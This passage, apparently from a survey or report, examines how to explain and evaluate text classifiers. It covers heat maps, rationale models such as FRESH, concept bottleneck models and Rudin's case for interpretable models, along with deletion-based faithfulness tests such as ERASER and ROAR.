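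These experiments show that people with no training can use highlighted words to catch a bad classifier, at least when the words are obvious nonsense. A shortcut made of sensible words, such as a bank's name in a phishing filter, would be much harder to spot than "Posting". The first experiment also had no group that saw the documents without highlights, so it is unclear how much the highlights added. Both text experiments used word-count classifiers, not deep networks. For simple models, we have good evidence that the maps were accurate. When Ribeiro and colleagues limited two interpretable classifiers to ten words per document, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that the classifiers had actually used. Nobody has a comparable list of the words a deep network actually used, so its maps can't be checked this way.

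*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) extended repair to deep classifiers. The last layer of the network combined 30 learned features. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it most, and ten crowd workers judged which class, if any, the phrases suited. A feature whose cloud is full of phrases like "love my" and "loves his" should not count towards a negative review, and it is irrelevant to classifying product types. The researchers set the weights of unsuitable features to zero and retrained the last layer. This improved networks trained on biased data and networks trained on texts unlike those they were later tested on. It is the best evidence here that word scores can help people fix a deep classifier, but the workers were judging summaries of the whole model. Thirty clouds are also manageable, but a standard BERT would need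 768, one for each number in its summary vector, which would be too many.

### Comparing two classifiers by their maps

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, made a different claim, that heat maps can show that a neural network is more understandable than a simpler classifier. They trained both kinds on 11,314 newsgroup messages in 20 categories. The simpler classifier, a word-count support vector machine, was almost as accurate as the best network on this task, with 80.10% of the test messages right compared with 80.19%.

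The two classifiers' maps, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, looked very different. On a message about space travel, the simpler classifier gave strong weight to "the", "is" and "of" when scoring the category "medicine", and treated "sickness" and "distress" as evidence against it. The network's map had fewer coloured words, and they were mostly on topic. The network also gave weight to "weightlessness", which was missing from the training data, because its word embeddings placed the word near related ones. Arras and colleagues then listed the 30 highest-scoring words per category over all test messages. The simpler classifier's list for "space" included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". In the training data, 79% of the occurrences of "henry" were in the space group.

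This is a useful demonstration of what maps can reveal, but it doesn't show that the network is easier to understand. The simpler classifier is a weighted sum, so its map is almost exact (the only arbitrary step is dividing the bias equally among the words). The classifier does use "the" and "henry", so the map is correct to highlight them, even though it looks less sensible. Arras and colleagues preferred the network's maps because the words looked sensible, which is a judgement of plausibility, and they did not test any readers.

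They also proposed a numerical measure, which adds up the embeddings of a document's words, weighted by their attribution scores, and tests how well the nearest neighbours of the resulting vector predict the document's topic. The network scored 0.8076 and the simpler classifier 0.7978, a difference significant only at the lenient 0.10 level. This small lead depended on giving a separate score to each of the 300 numbers in a word's embedding, which a heat map cannot display. With one score per word, the network scored 0.7847, lower than the simpler classifier.

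### Pooling maps over a whole dataset

Developers can look for patterns across documents by combining many maps. The lists that Arras and colleagues made were an early way to do this, and Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) developed a fuller one in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*. They scored every token in a document by the size of its gradient, kept the five highest scores and set all other words in the vocabulary to zero. This turned every document into a list of numbers of the same length, so a standard clustering algorithm could group documents in which the same words scored highest.

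They tried this on a BERT classifier of film reviews with 93% accuracy, using 2,500 reviews that it had labelled negative. One of the five clusters had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top terms. These reviews contained ratings such as "3 out of 10", which reveal the reviewer's verdict. Such ratings appeared in 98% of the cluster's reviews, and the cluster contained half of all the reviews with ratings. In the best cluster from methods that ignored the heat maps, only 16% of reviews had ratings. A developer looking at maps one by one might have seen a highlighted "3" and dismissed it.

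Pooled maps can also identify words that trigger a classifier regardless of context. Ebert and colleagues took the ten words with the highest average scores in toxic Wikipedia comments and inserted them, one at a time, into 10,000 harmless comments, which raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.41 on average. Words chosen only for their statistical association with the toxic label raised it by 0.31, so the maps contained information about the model that the data alone did not. The advantage was much smaller for explaining individual mistakes. Similar heat maps in the training data suggested a reason for 22 of 28 puzzling errors, and plain word statistics did so for 20. Ebert and colleagues accept that this difference may not be meaningful.

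The choice of attribution method mattered a great deal. Integrated gradients did poorly at finding the film ratings, so a developer using that popular method could have missed them. How the scores are combined also matters, as *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) explains. If a tool ranks words by the share of their occurrences that are highlighted, a word that occurs once and is highlighted once gets the top score. If the tool instead uses the square root of the number of highlights, "the" scores 10 after 100 accidental highlights in 10,000 occurrences, while a real shortcut highlighted all 64 times it occurs scores 8.

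Pooling also discards word order, so it cannot find a shortcut that depends on a phrase's position or on the length of the document. To find such patterns, *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model that reads batches of training texts, proposes patterns in wording, structure or the relation between parts of a text, and writes each one as a rule that a program can check. Another compromise is to pool only similar cases. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) grouped word scores by the function of each utterance in a conversation, and the results explained individual predictions better than scores pooled over the whole dataset. All of this is mainly work for developers, since an analyst looking at one email has nothing to pool, but a developer could give analysts the resulting list of suspect words.

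### Faithful enough for a purpose

The moderate defence is that heat maps, though inaccurate, may be accurate enough. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg object to researchers repeatedly refuting explanation methods with single counterexamples. Every simplification loses something, so a search for failures will always succeed and reveals little about whether the method is useful. They propose judging how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, since it might work for film reviews and fail for question answering. They also suggest judging faithfulness for particular kinds of input, or even single documents, so that a tool could show only the maps that deserve confidence. But they leave the criteria for the field to work out.

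*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a definition that could fill this gap, although it comes from advocates of built-in interpretability. For a given model, set of input changes and tolerance, an explanation is faithful if its scores predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. A classifier trained only on complete emails would fail the second condition for any explanation method that deletes words.

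The first condition shows why "faithful enough" means nothing until someone specifies the changes. The invented "not bad" classifier from earlier is an example, with an allowed error of 1.

| Change to "not bad" | Actual drop | Drop predicted by deletion scores (5, 3) | Drop predicted by Shapley values (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "not" | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Remove "bad" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Remove both | 2 | 8 | 2 |

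The deletion scores are faithful for removing one word and badly wrong for removing both, and the Shapley values are the reverse.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested attribution methods on 100 cases with Tev1-0.8B, a small decision model of the same type as Jev. Removing the words that LIME and two versions of SHAP ranked highest reduced the model's confidence more than removing words chosen by one-word deletion or at random. A developer can use this result to choose a method for this model, but not to determine whether the best one is good enough.

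The moderate view therefore needs more support than a favourable faithfulness score. Its defenders have to name the classifier, the kind of document and the use, and justify how unfaithful the maps can be for that use. If analysts will use the maps to predict the model's behaviour or find its flaws, defenders must show that the faithfulness scores stay within that limit and that readers draw the right conclusions from the maps. For checking individual labels, they only have to show that analysts make better decisions with the maps than without them, even if the maps are unfaithful.

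### Defenders in 2025 and 2026

Recent defenders mostly claim that post-hoc explanations are useful, which is weaker than claiming that they are enough. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) point out in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on those experts anyway. They cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system's output included highlighted image regions, partly because they overruled it more often when it was wrong. They also suggest safeguards, such as making users wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the system's. The comparison with experts is limited because a heat map, unlike a colleague, can't answer follow-up questions. The accuracy result is more persuasive, but it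 may not apply to text, because a radiologist can check a highlighted patch against visible anatomy, while a highlighted word may offer nothing comparable to check. Hatherley and colleagues also say that post-hoc explanations are no "silver bullet".

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) answers the objection that an approximate explanation is a false one by arguing that scientists often learn from simplified models, provided they know where the simplification fails and test what it predicts. Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue in which attribution maps suggested that certain cell clusters lie closer to fat cells in people with type 2 diabetes, and the researchers then confirmed this with separate measurements. This is a good defence of using maps to generate hypotheses. But a content moderator with a queue of posts has no time to run a follow-up study on each one.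 Oh also limits the argument to scientific uses and admits to having no measurable standard for when an approximation is close enough.

In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) defend highlighting, but they consider the scattered single-token scores that the usual methods produce hard to interpret. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to highlight continuous passages instead. So far they have tested it on DNA sequences. When the network's mask dimmed the less important parts, the classifier's accuracy at the broadest of three levels of classification fell only from 99.05% to 98.39%. But about two thirds of the tokens had mask values above one half, so the highlighting covered most of the sequence. When they rounded the mask so that each token was either fully visible or hidden, which is closer to what a person sees in a highlighted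 text, accuracy fell to 76.42%.

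## The case for classifiers that are interpretable by design

Some researchers think organisations should build classifiers that people can follow instead of explaining opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin defines a black box as a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes banning the use of black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well.

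Whether a model counts as interpretable depends on the definition. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency: a person may be able to work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, explain what each input and weight means, or prove that training will settle on a single solution. The three-word phishing filter meets all three conditions. Nobody could work through a filter with 50,000 weights, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a very large linear model. Individual weights can also mislead, since a model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether it also includes signs of old age or weak immunity.

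Lipton gives two warnings about post-hoc explanations. Changing a single pixel of an image can produce a very different saliency map, and developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up with ones that are persuasive but misleading. University officials, for example, credited admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", which often disguised discrimination. Lipton doesn't reject post-hoc explanation, which leaves the model's accuracy intact, but asks anyone who offers it to set a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it.

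### Rudin's objections to explaining afterwards

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This is true of explanations meant to replace the classifier, which is how Rudin uses the word, but a heat map has a much narrower purpose. A deletion score, for instance, measures exactly how removing one word from one document changes the classifier's output. The score is accurate even though it leaves out almost everything else about the classifier. The error comes when a reader applies it to other texts or other changes, as analysts must when they predict the classifier's behaviour or look for its flaws.

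An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model makes them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history, which correlate with race, could produce the same pattern. Heat maps are less prone to this mistake. LIME makes copies of an email and deletes words from them at random, so some copies contain only one of two words that always occur together in real emails. The model it fits to the classifier's scores on these copies can then show which of the two words the classifier responds to. The drawback is that the classifier has to score texts with missing words.

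Rudin also argues that an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and since nobody knows which 10%, nobody can rely on any single explanation. Taken literally, this would also rule out classifiers that are 90% accurate, which analysts use every day. But wrong heat maps usually go unnoticed because there is no record of the classifier's true reasons to compare them with, whereas wrong labels are often discovered, for instance when a recipient reports the email.

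The wrong explanations may also cluster on the emails that the classifier mislabels. Suppose a filter labels 1,000 emails and gets 50 wrong, and that 100 of the maps are wrong. If the wrong maps are spread evenly, only five of the 50 mislabelled emails have one. If unusual emails cause errors in both the classifier and the explanation method, the number could be 40, and the maps would mislead the analyst in most of the cases where they were needed. The faithfulness figure is 90% either way, so such a figure is most useful when it covers the cases that analysts will check. It also measures agreement on predictions, and the COMPAS example shows that an explanation can get the prediction right for the wrong reason, so the share of correct explanations could be lower than 90%.

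The objection that applies best to text is that a map shows which parts of the input a model used but not how it used them. Rudin gives two maps of the same photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute. They look essentially the same. Text maps have some advantages here, since words have meanings and most methods give signed scores. In the phishing filter, the map for "legitimate" is the map for "phishing" with the colours swapped. But if a classifier flags "this heat will kill me" as a threat and the map highlights "kill", a moderator can't tell whether the classifier misread the sentence or reacts to that word everywhere. Rudin also complains that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label, but a tool can easily show the map for the runner-up as well.

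Rudin concedes more to explanation methods than her paper's title suggests. Researchers noticed that their neural network for reading x-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the images, which described the equipment, not the patient. According to Rudin, an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this.

### Accurate simple models, mostly for tables

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. This matters because few organisations would accept interpretable models if they were always much less accurate. The main example is again COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a learned list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three,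 and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check the prediction in a minute and dispute the number of priors.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect such models elsewhere. If many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This is plausible, but Rudin presents it as a theory that may not hold, and it doesn't help a developer find the simple model.

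The evidence comes mostly from tables of data, whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or number of arrests. Rudin acknowledges this and adds that the choice of algorithm does affect accuracy for images and speech, where the inputs are pixels and sound files. Text falls in between, since a word means more than a pixel but less than a column such as age. One of Rudin's own projects, which predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, included free-text repair tickets. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The best models were simple ones, but they used features that the team had built and refined over several rounds, and the text in an analyst's inbox doesn't come with such features.

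For some text tasks, Rudin may be right anyway. In the newsgroup comparison described earlier, a word-count classifier came within a tenth of a percentage point of a neural network, though that was in 2016, before transformers. How words combine matters more for judging tone or intent than for sorting by topic, which depends heavily on vocabulary.

### Rationale models

A rationale model keeps the neural networks but restricts what they can see. One network, the selector, picks a passage, and another, the predictor, labels the document from that passage alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a model to predict star ratings from beer reviews:

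1. The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of being kept.
2. The program draws a selection from these probabilities and deletes the other words.
3. The predictor estimates the rating from what is left.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average of

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and deleted words).

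The λ₁ term keeps the passage short, and the λ₂ term keeps it in one piece. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which are within the range that Lei and colleagues used, four consecutive words in the middle of a review add 0.0024 to the loss, and four scattered words add 0.0060. The squared error of their full-text network was about 0.009, so the difference is large enough to matter. Keeping or deleting a word is a yes-or-no choice, which has no gradient. The program therefore tries random selections and makes those with a low loss more likely, without needing anyone to mark passages by hand.

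The model's error was close to that of the full-text network, though it used only a small share of the words. To see whether it chose sensible passages, Lei and colleagues used 994 reviews in which people had tagged each sentence with the aspect of the beer it described. When the model rated appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, and the equivalent figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. Drinkers who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste, and ratings of different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model could rate one aspect from words about another. The researchers therefore trained on reviews in which the ratings diverged, and their results depend on that choice. A company with a similar shortcut in its data might not know that it needed to select its training data this way.

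Training both networks together is also unstable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) train in separate stages, using a method called FRESH. They first train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and compute attribution scores for its predictions from gradients or attention weights. They then keep only the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, and train a second classifier on these extracts. The extracts come from a heat map, but the map doesn't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the second one receives only the extracts.

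This meets Rudin's worry about explanations that might be wrong. The analyst knows for certain that the words outside the passage did not reach the predictor. The cost in accuracy varied a great deal between datasets (scores are F1 out of 100):

| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 90 | 81 | 74 |
| News topics | 20% | 94 | 91 | 92 |
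| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 73 | 68 | 53 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews | 30% | 95 | 94 | 87 |
| Checking answers against a passage | 20% | 68 | 67 | 64 |

Each column shows the best variant for each task, which makes the rationale models look slightly better than they are. The loss was greatest on single sentences, which average 17 words, so the predictor saw only three or four. Film reviews average 728 words and still have over 200 left after the cut. Across five training runs with different random starts, the older method scored from 47 to 84 on the single sentences, while FRESH scored from 80 to 82.

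A drop from 90 to 81 nearly doubles the errors. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, report that FRESH's error increases by 90% for these sentences and 50% for news topics. A moderation team would need a very good reason to accept such an increase.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify 100 film reviews from the extracts alone. The readers got 92% right from FRESH's continuous passages and 84% right from random passages of the same length. Most of a film review reveals the reviewer's opinion, so an extract that makes sense to a reader is weak evidence that the selector chose well.

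### What a selected passage can hide

The selector is itself a neural network, or depends on the scores of one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't readily show why it selected a particular passage, and that they don't clearly understand how the predictor uses it. So a rationale model guarantees that the predictor received only the selected passage, but Rudin's complaint that nobody knows what the model did with it still applies.

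Jacovi and Goldberg show that the passage can also mislead. In their invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The model labels the review negative and selects "disappointed". But the word "Iran" had already produced the negative label inside the selector, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would reverse the label.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose "disappointed" appears in 60 negative reviews and 40 positive ones, where it is usually part of "not disappointed", so on its own it is weak evidence. If the selector passes the word on only after classifying a review as negative from other words, and nine in ten of those classifications are right, then 90% of the "disappointed" passages that reach the predictor come from negative reviews. The predictor learns to treat the word as strong evidence,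 and training reinforces this behavior in both networks. An analyst who sees the passage would think the model had misread a negative-sounding word, when it had judged the film by its country. Deleting "Iran" and rerunning the whole system would expose the problem, so even a model that is interpretable by design may need a post-hoc test.

The selector can also pass its decision to the predictor through the positions of the words it selects, for example by choosing words near the start for one label and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg tested for this by training a separate network to guess the model's label from these positions alone. For news topics, where random guessing among four labels gets 25%, the network reached 41% on the 2016 method and 35% on FRESH. On long film reviews, where random guessing between two labels gets 50%, it reached 69% and 54%. The positions therefore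 carried some information about the label, though Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this doesn't prove the predictors used it.

The proposed remedy is to reverse the order. The predictor labels the full text, the selector then looks for a passage that would get the same label by itself, and the system checks that it does. Accuracy doesn't fall, because the label comes from the full text. But the passage is now only supporting evidence, highlighted after the fact. Although it is guaranteed to get the same label by itself, the rest of the document may have mattered just as much.

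In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) similarly train a single model to label the complete text and score every token in the same pass. Training rewards token scores for which the highlighted part alone still gets the right label and the remaining text does not. They expect no loss of accuracy. The model also gives a separate highlight for each label, which most earlier rationale models could not do. This would help a moderator reviewing a post that is both spam and harassment. But this model, too, cannot guarantee that the text outside the highlight played no part in the prediction.

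### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives little reason to think that short passages are enough for classifying difficult documents. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) reports on classifiers that use pathology reports to identify where a cancer began. People had marked the words that justified each answer, about 4% of the text. Classifiers trained only on these words did far worse than those trained on full reports, and also far worse than those trained on the reports with these words removed. Classifiers evidently need more than the words a person would cite as the reason. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that a passage can sometimes give the correct label a higher probability than the full text does, because the other words are noise. However, the passages that scored well by this measure were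 not reliably the ones that improved classification when used in training.

Much of the newer work uses concepts instead of passages. A concept bottleneck model first scores a document on a list of concepts, such as "service" and "food quality" for a restaurant review, and then predicts the label from those scores alone. The last step can be a weighted sum that an analyst can read, much like the phishing filter. An early version for text used a language model to find the concepts. *ClinStructor* (2025) notes that this version was expensive to run and that its developers tested it only on simple tasks with about 250 examples.

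Later versions handle more data. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from tens of thousands of features extracted from a language model's internal activity and keeps only those it needs to imitate an existing classifier. For news topics, about 94 concepts gave 90.4% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes), within 0.2 points of the classifier it imitated. But the ordinary BERT model in the table above scored 94 on the same task, so the gap to a good unrestricted classifier is probably closer to four points, although the two measures differ slightly. In a second test, 30 concepts matched a weaker classifier at 70.5%, while a linear model using all 9,710 available features reached 88.25%.

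Concept models do better on abusive language than one might expect. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), a concept model for recognising hate speech and replies to it beat fine-tuned transformers on two of five datasets, though a large unrestricted transformer had the best average F1, 71.3. Versions that combined the concepts with a smaller transformer's internal representation beat that transformer on four of the five datasets. However, their labels no longer depend only on readable concepts, so they are weak evidence that a classifier can be interpretable without performing worse.

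In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach small modules to several layers of a transformer and predict the label from the modules' concept values. On toxic comments, the model's performance stayed close to that of an unrestricted one. On fine-grained emotions it lost accuracy, especially on rare labels, but a variant that started from a network already trained for the task recovered much of the loss. To check that the model uses its concepts, they switch off the ones that most support a label and compare the effect with switching off the same number at random. A heat map doesn't offer this control over the classifier's own variables. But part of the explanation is still post hoc, because the concepts have no names until a language model proposes them after training, based on typical phrases. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a convincing name with little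 evidence behind it can mislead.

The accuracy gap for FRESH ranges from about one point on long film reviews to nine on single sentences. The gap is around four points for the best small set of news concepts, and it disappears on some hate-speech datasets. The unrestricted models in these comparisons are small by the standards of late 2026, so the gap to the best available classifier could be larger. Rudin's milder proposal would suit this situation. It would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For text, a word-count classifier and a concept model would be a reasonable minimum. A team that found a gap of one point would struggle to justify the black box.

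## Testing a heat map by deleting words

With a rationale model, an analyst at least knows which words reached the predictor. A heat map of an ordinary classifier gives no such guarantee, so researchers test it by deleting the highlighted words. If those words matter, the classifier should become less confident. The test takes little compute and doesn't require knowing the classifier's true reasons. Most claims that an attribution method is faithful are based on some version of this test.

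### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, proposed two measures that later studies use widely. Both start from the probability p that the classifier gives to its predicted label:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top-ranked words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top-ranked words alone)

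Suppose a filter gives an email a 0.90 probability of being phishing. The probability falls to 0.40 without the five most highlighted words, and to 0.75 with only those five. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.50, and sufficiency is the second, 0.15. A good map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means the words do suffice. Either score can be negative. If removing the words had raised the probability to 0.95, comprehensiveness would be −0.05, and the map would probably have highlighted words that counted against the label.

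The two measures catch different faults. The earlier classifier gives +2 to any review containing "superb", "excellent" or both. If a review contains both words and the map highlights only "superb", that word alone produces the full score, so sufficiency is a perfect 0. But deleting it doesn't change the score, because "excellent" is still there, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which is poor.

Both results depend on how many words count as top-ranked, so DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the drops in score. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Other researchers remove one word at a time until none remain. In the "not bad" example, removing "not" first lowers the score by 5, and then removing "bad" leaves it 2 below the original, so the average drop is 3.5. Removing "bad" first gives drops of 3 and 2, which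 average 2.5.

The test uses only the order in which a method ranks the words. All the methods compared earlier rank "not" above "bad", so they all score 3.5, even though some colour "bad" as strongly positive and others as neutral. A method with a perfect score could still colour words too strongly or too faintly, so the test doesn't justify reading one word as twice as important as another.

### Results for text classifiers

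DeYoung and colleagues compared three sources of word scores and a random ranking on BERT-based classifiers. The table gives their results for film reviews and checking claims against sources. The last column for each task shows how well the scores rank human-marked words above the others.

| Method | Reviews: compr. | Reviews: suff. | Reviews: human marks | Claims: compr. | Claims: suff. | Claims: human marks |
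|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.235 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

DeYoung and colleagues could use BERT on five datasets, and LIME had the best comprehensiveness on all of them. Attention weights were barely better than random on the claims, so a fact-checker shown an attention map would have learned almost nothing about the classifier. On the two datasets with very long documents, they had to use a weaker classifier, and nearly all the comprehensiveness scores were close to zero.

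Atanasova and colleagues ran a broader comparison and reached a different ranking. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text word by word) and BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and doing the same for tweets. They tested LIME, sampled Shapley values, one-word deletion and three gradient methods. The gradient methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input, and guided backpropagation, which passes only non-negative gradients through parts of the network.

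They scored each method on five criteria. To test faithfulness, they masked words in order of importance, 10% at a time until all were masked, and measured how far the classifier's performance fell. They also measured agreement with human-marked words and how well the scores predicted the classifier's confidence. The last two criteria measured consistency, or whether similar activity inside the network came with similar heat maps. One compared separately trained copies of a classifier, and the other compared documents. The table shows which method had the best average across all five.

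| Classifier | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LIME | gradient | gradient × input |
| Convolutional network | gradient × input | gradient | LIME |
| LSTM | gradient × input | gradient × input | guided backpropagation |

Gradient methods came first or second in all nine settings and did best on faithfulness alone. LIME, Shapley values and one-word deletion were better only at indicating the classifier's confidence, and they took much longer to compute. Some methods sometimes scored below a random heat map. For BERT on film reviews, the random map averaged 0.517, compared with 0.481 for Shapley values and 0.323 for one-word deletion.

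The best-scoring gradient maps combine the numbers for each token by taking their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, which loses the sign. Averaging the numbers keeps the sign and ranks words in the same order as the gradient × input formula given earlier, but it did far worse. For BERT on sentence pairs, gradient × input scored 0.796 with the norm and 0.364 with the average. A tool labeled "gradient × input" could therefore be using one of the best methods in this study or one of the worst.

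### Why human-marked words measure plausibility

Both studies measure agreement with human-marked words, but this does not test faithfulness. People mark the words that justify the correct label, while the classifier may have used others. In the newsgroup example, a faithful map highlights "Posting", which nobody would mark as evidence of atheism. The map would score badly, although it is the one a developer needs. An unfaithful method that highlighted religious words whatever the classifier did would score well.

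On film reviews, attention weights agreed best with people and LIME worst of the three, but the order was reversed for comprehensiveness. Atanasova and colleagues likewise found that high faithfulness and high human agreement did not necessarily go together. They also computed the maps for the correct label even when the classifier had chosen another, so some of the maps explain a decision that the classifier didn't make. Agreement is still useful, since a map that resembles a person's own reasons is probably easier to read. The ranking in the last table averages five criteria, including agreement, so a map's rank depends partly on how sensible it looks to people.

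### The damage that deletion does

The main objection to deletion tests is that a text with missing words is unlike anything the classifier was trained on. If the classifier's confidence falls after a tool deletes "verify" and "account", it may have been relying on those words, or it may just handle broken sentences poorly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in image classification. Their network got 76.68% of ordinary photographs right, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. When they trained a new network on photographs altered in the same way, it got 63.53% right. The altered photographs therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and most of the first drop came from their being unfamiliar to the network. They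 also built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. Deleting the useless inputs first quickly lowered an existing classifier's accuracy, so the test would have given the worst possible ranking a good score.

Comparing a map with a random one helps, because deleting random words does damage too. The comparison isn't fully fair, though, because deleting a whole phrase may leave a readable sentence where deleting scattered words does not. The test also favours methods that resemble it. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the known criticisms. For example, a method that scores each word by deleting it alone ranks first the word whose removal lowers the classifier's score most, so no other method can beat it at the first step. Researchers still rely on the plain test. Han and colleagues, for example, used it to grade their 2025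 method, without retraining the classifier.

The damage doesn't matter to a moderator who only wants to know whether a post would pass the filter without a certain insult. The objection applies when someone uses the map to look for flaws in the classifier or to justify a decision, because the map must then show what the classifier used in the intact document.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They delete the top-ranked inputs from every training and test example, train a new network on the altered data, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than after random deletion, the map's top-ranked inputs were useful to the classifier. In their image experiments, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of such maps did much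 better.

Text adds a complication, because documents repeat themselves. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful map may highlight only "great". Once that word is gone, a retrained classifier can learn to use "liked", and its accuracy barely falls. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, dealt with this by computing new maps at every step:

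1. Train a classifier and compute a map for every document.
2. Replace the top 10% of the tokens with a mask token.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked documents and measure its performance.
4. Compute new maps from the new classifier, mask another 10%, and repeat until nothing is left.

They summarise the outcome in one number. A map that does no better than random gets 0, and a map that removes all the useful information at the first step gets 100. They tested attention weights and three gradient methods on eight datasets, with an LSTM and with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Some of the results for two of the methods were:

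| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| Artificial question answering | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients was the best of the three gradient methods for RoBERTa on sentence pairs but worse than random for the LSTM on the same data. It also takes about 50 times as long to compute as the plain gradient. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method for all text classifiers, and that developers have to measure faithfulness for their own model and task. The largest falls in performance usually came within the first 10% or 20% of the tokens, and the rest of the ranking was noisier, which is a good reason to colour only the strongest words.

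Masking words before retraining can give away the correct label, because the maps that select those words explain that label. If "bad" disappears from the negative reviews but stays in the positive ones, the new classifier learns that "bad" means a positive review. In one case, performance rose slightly as more words disappeared. According to Madsen and colleagues, this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

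Scores can also rise when a heat map gains no information about the network, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed with images in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred finished heat maps without using the network or the picture, and this improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The test apparently rewards deleting one solid patch. When they removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, a retrained network still got 71% right, but when they removed half as a single random rectangle, it got 28%. The equivalent in text would be a map that highlights whole phrases, though their experiments don't cover that case.

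The most serious limitation for an organisation is that the retrained classifier is not the one its analysts use. The test can show whether a method tends to find useful words for this type of network and task, but not whether the deployed classifier's maps are right.

### Training the classifier to expect gaps

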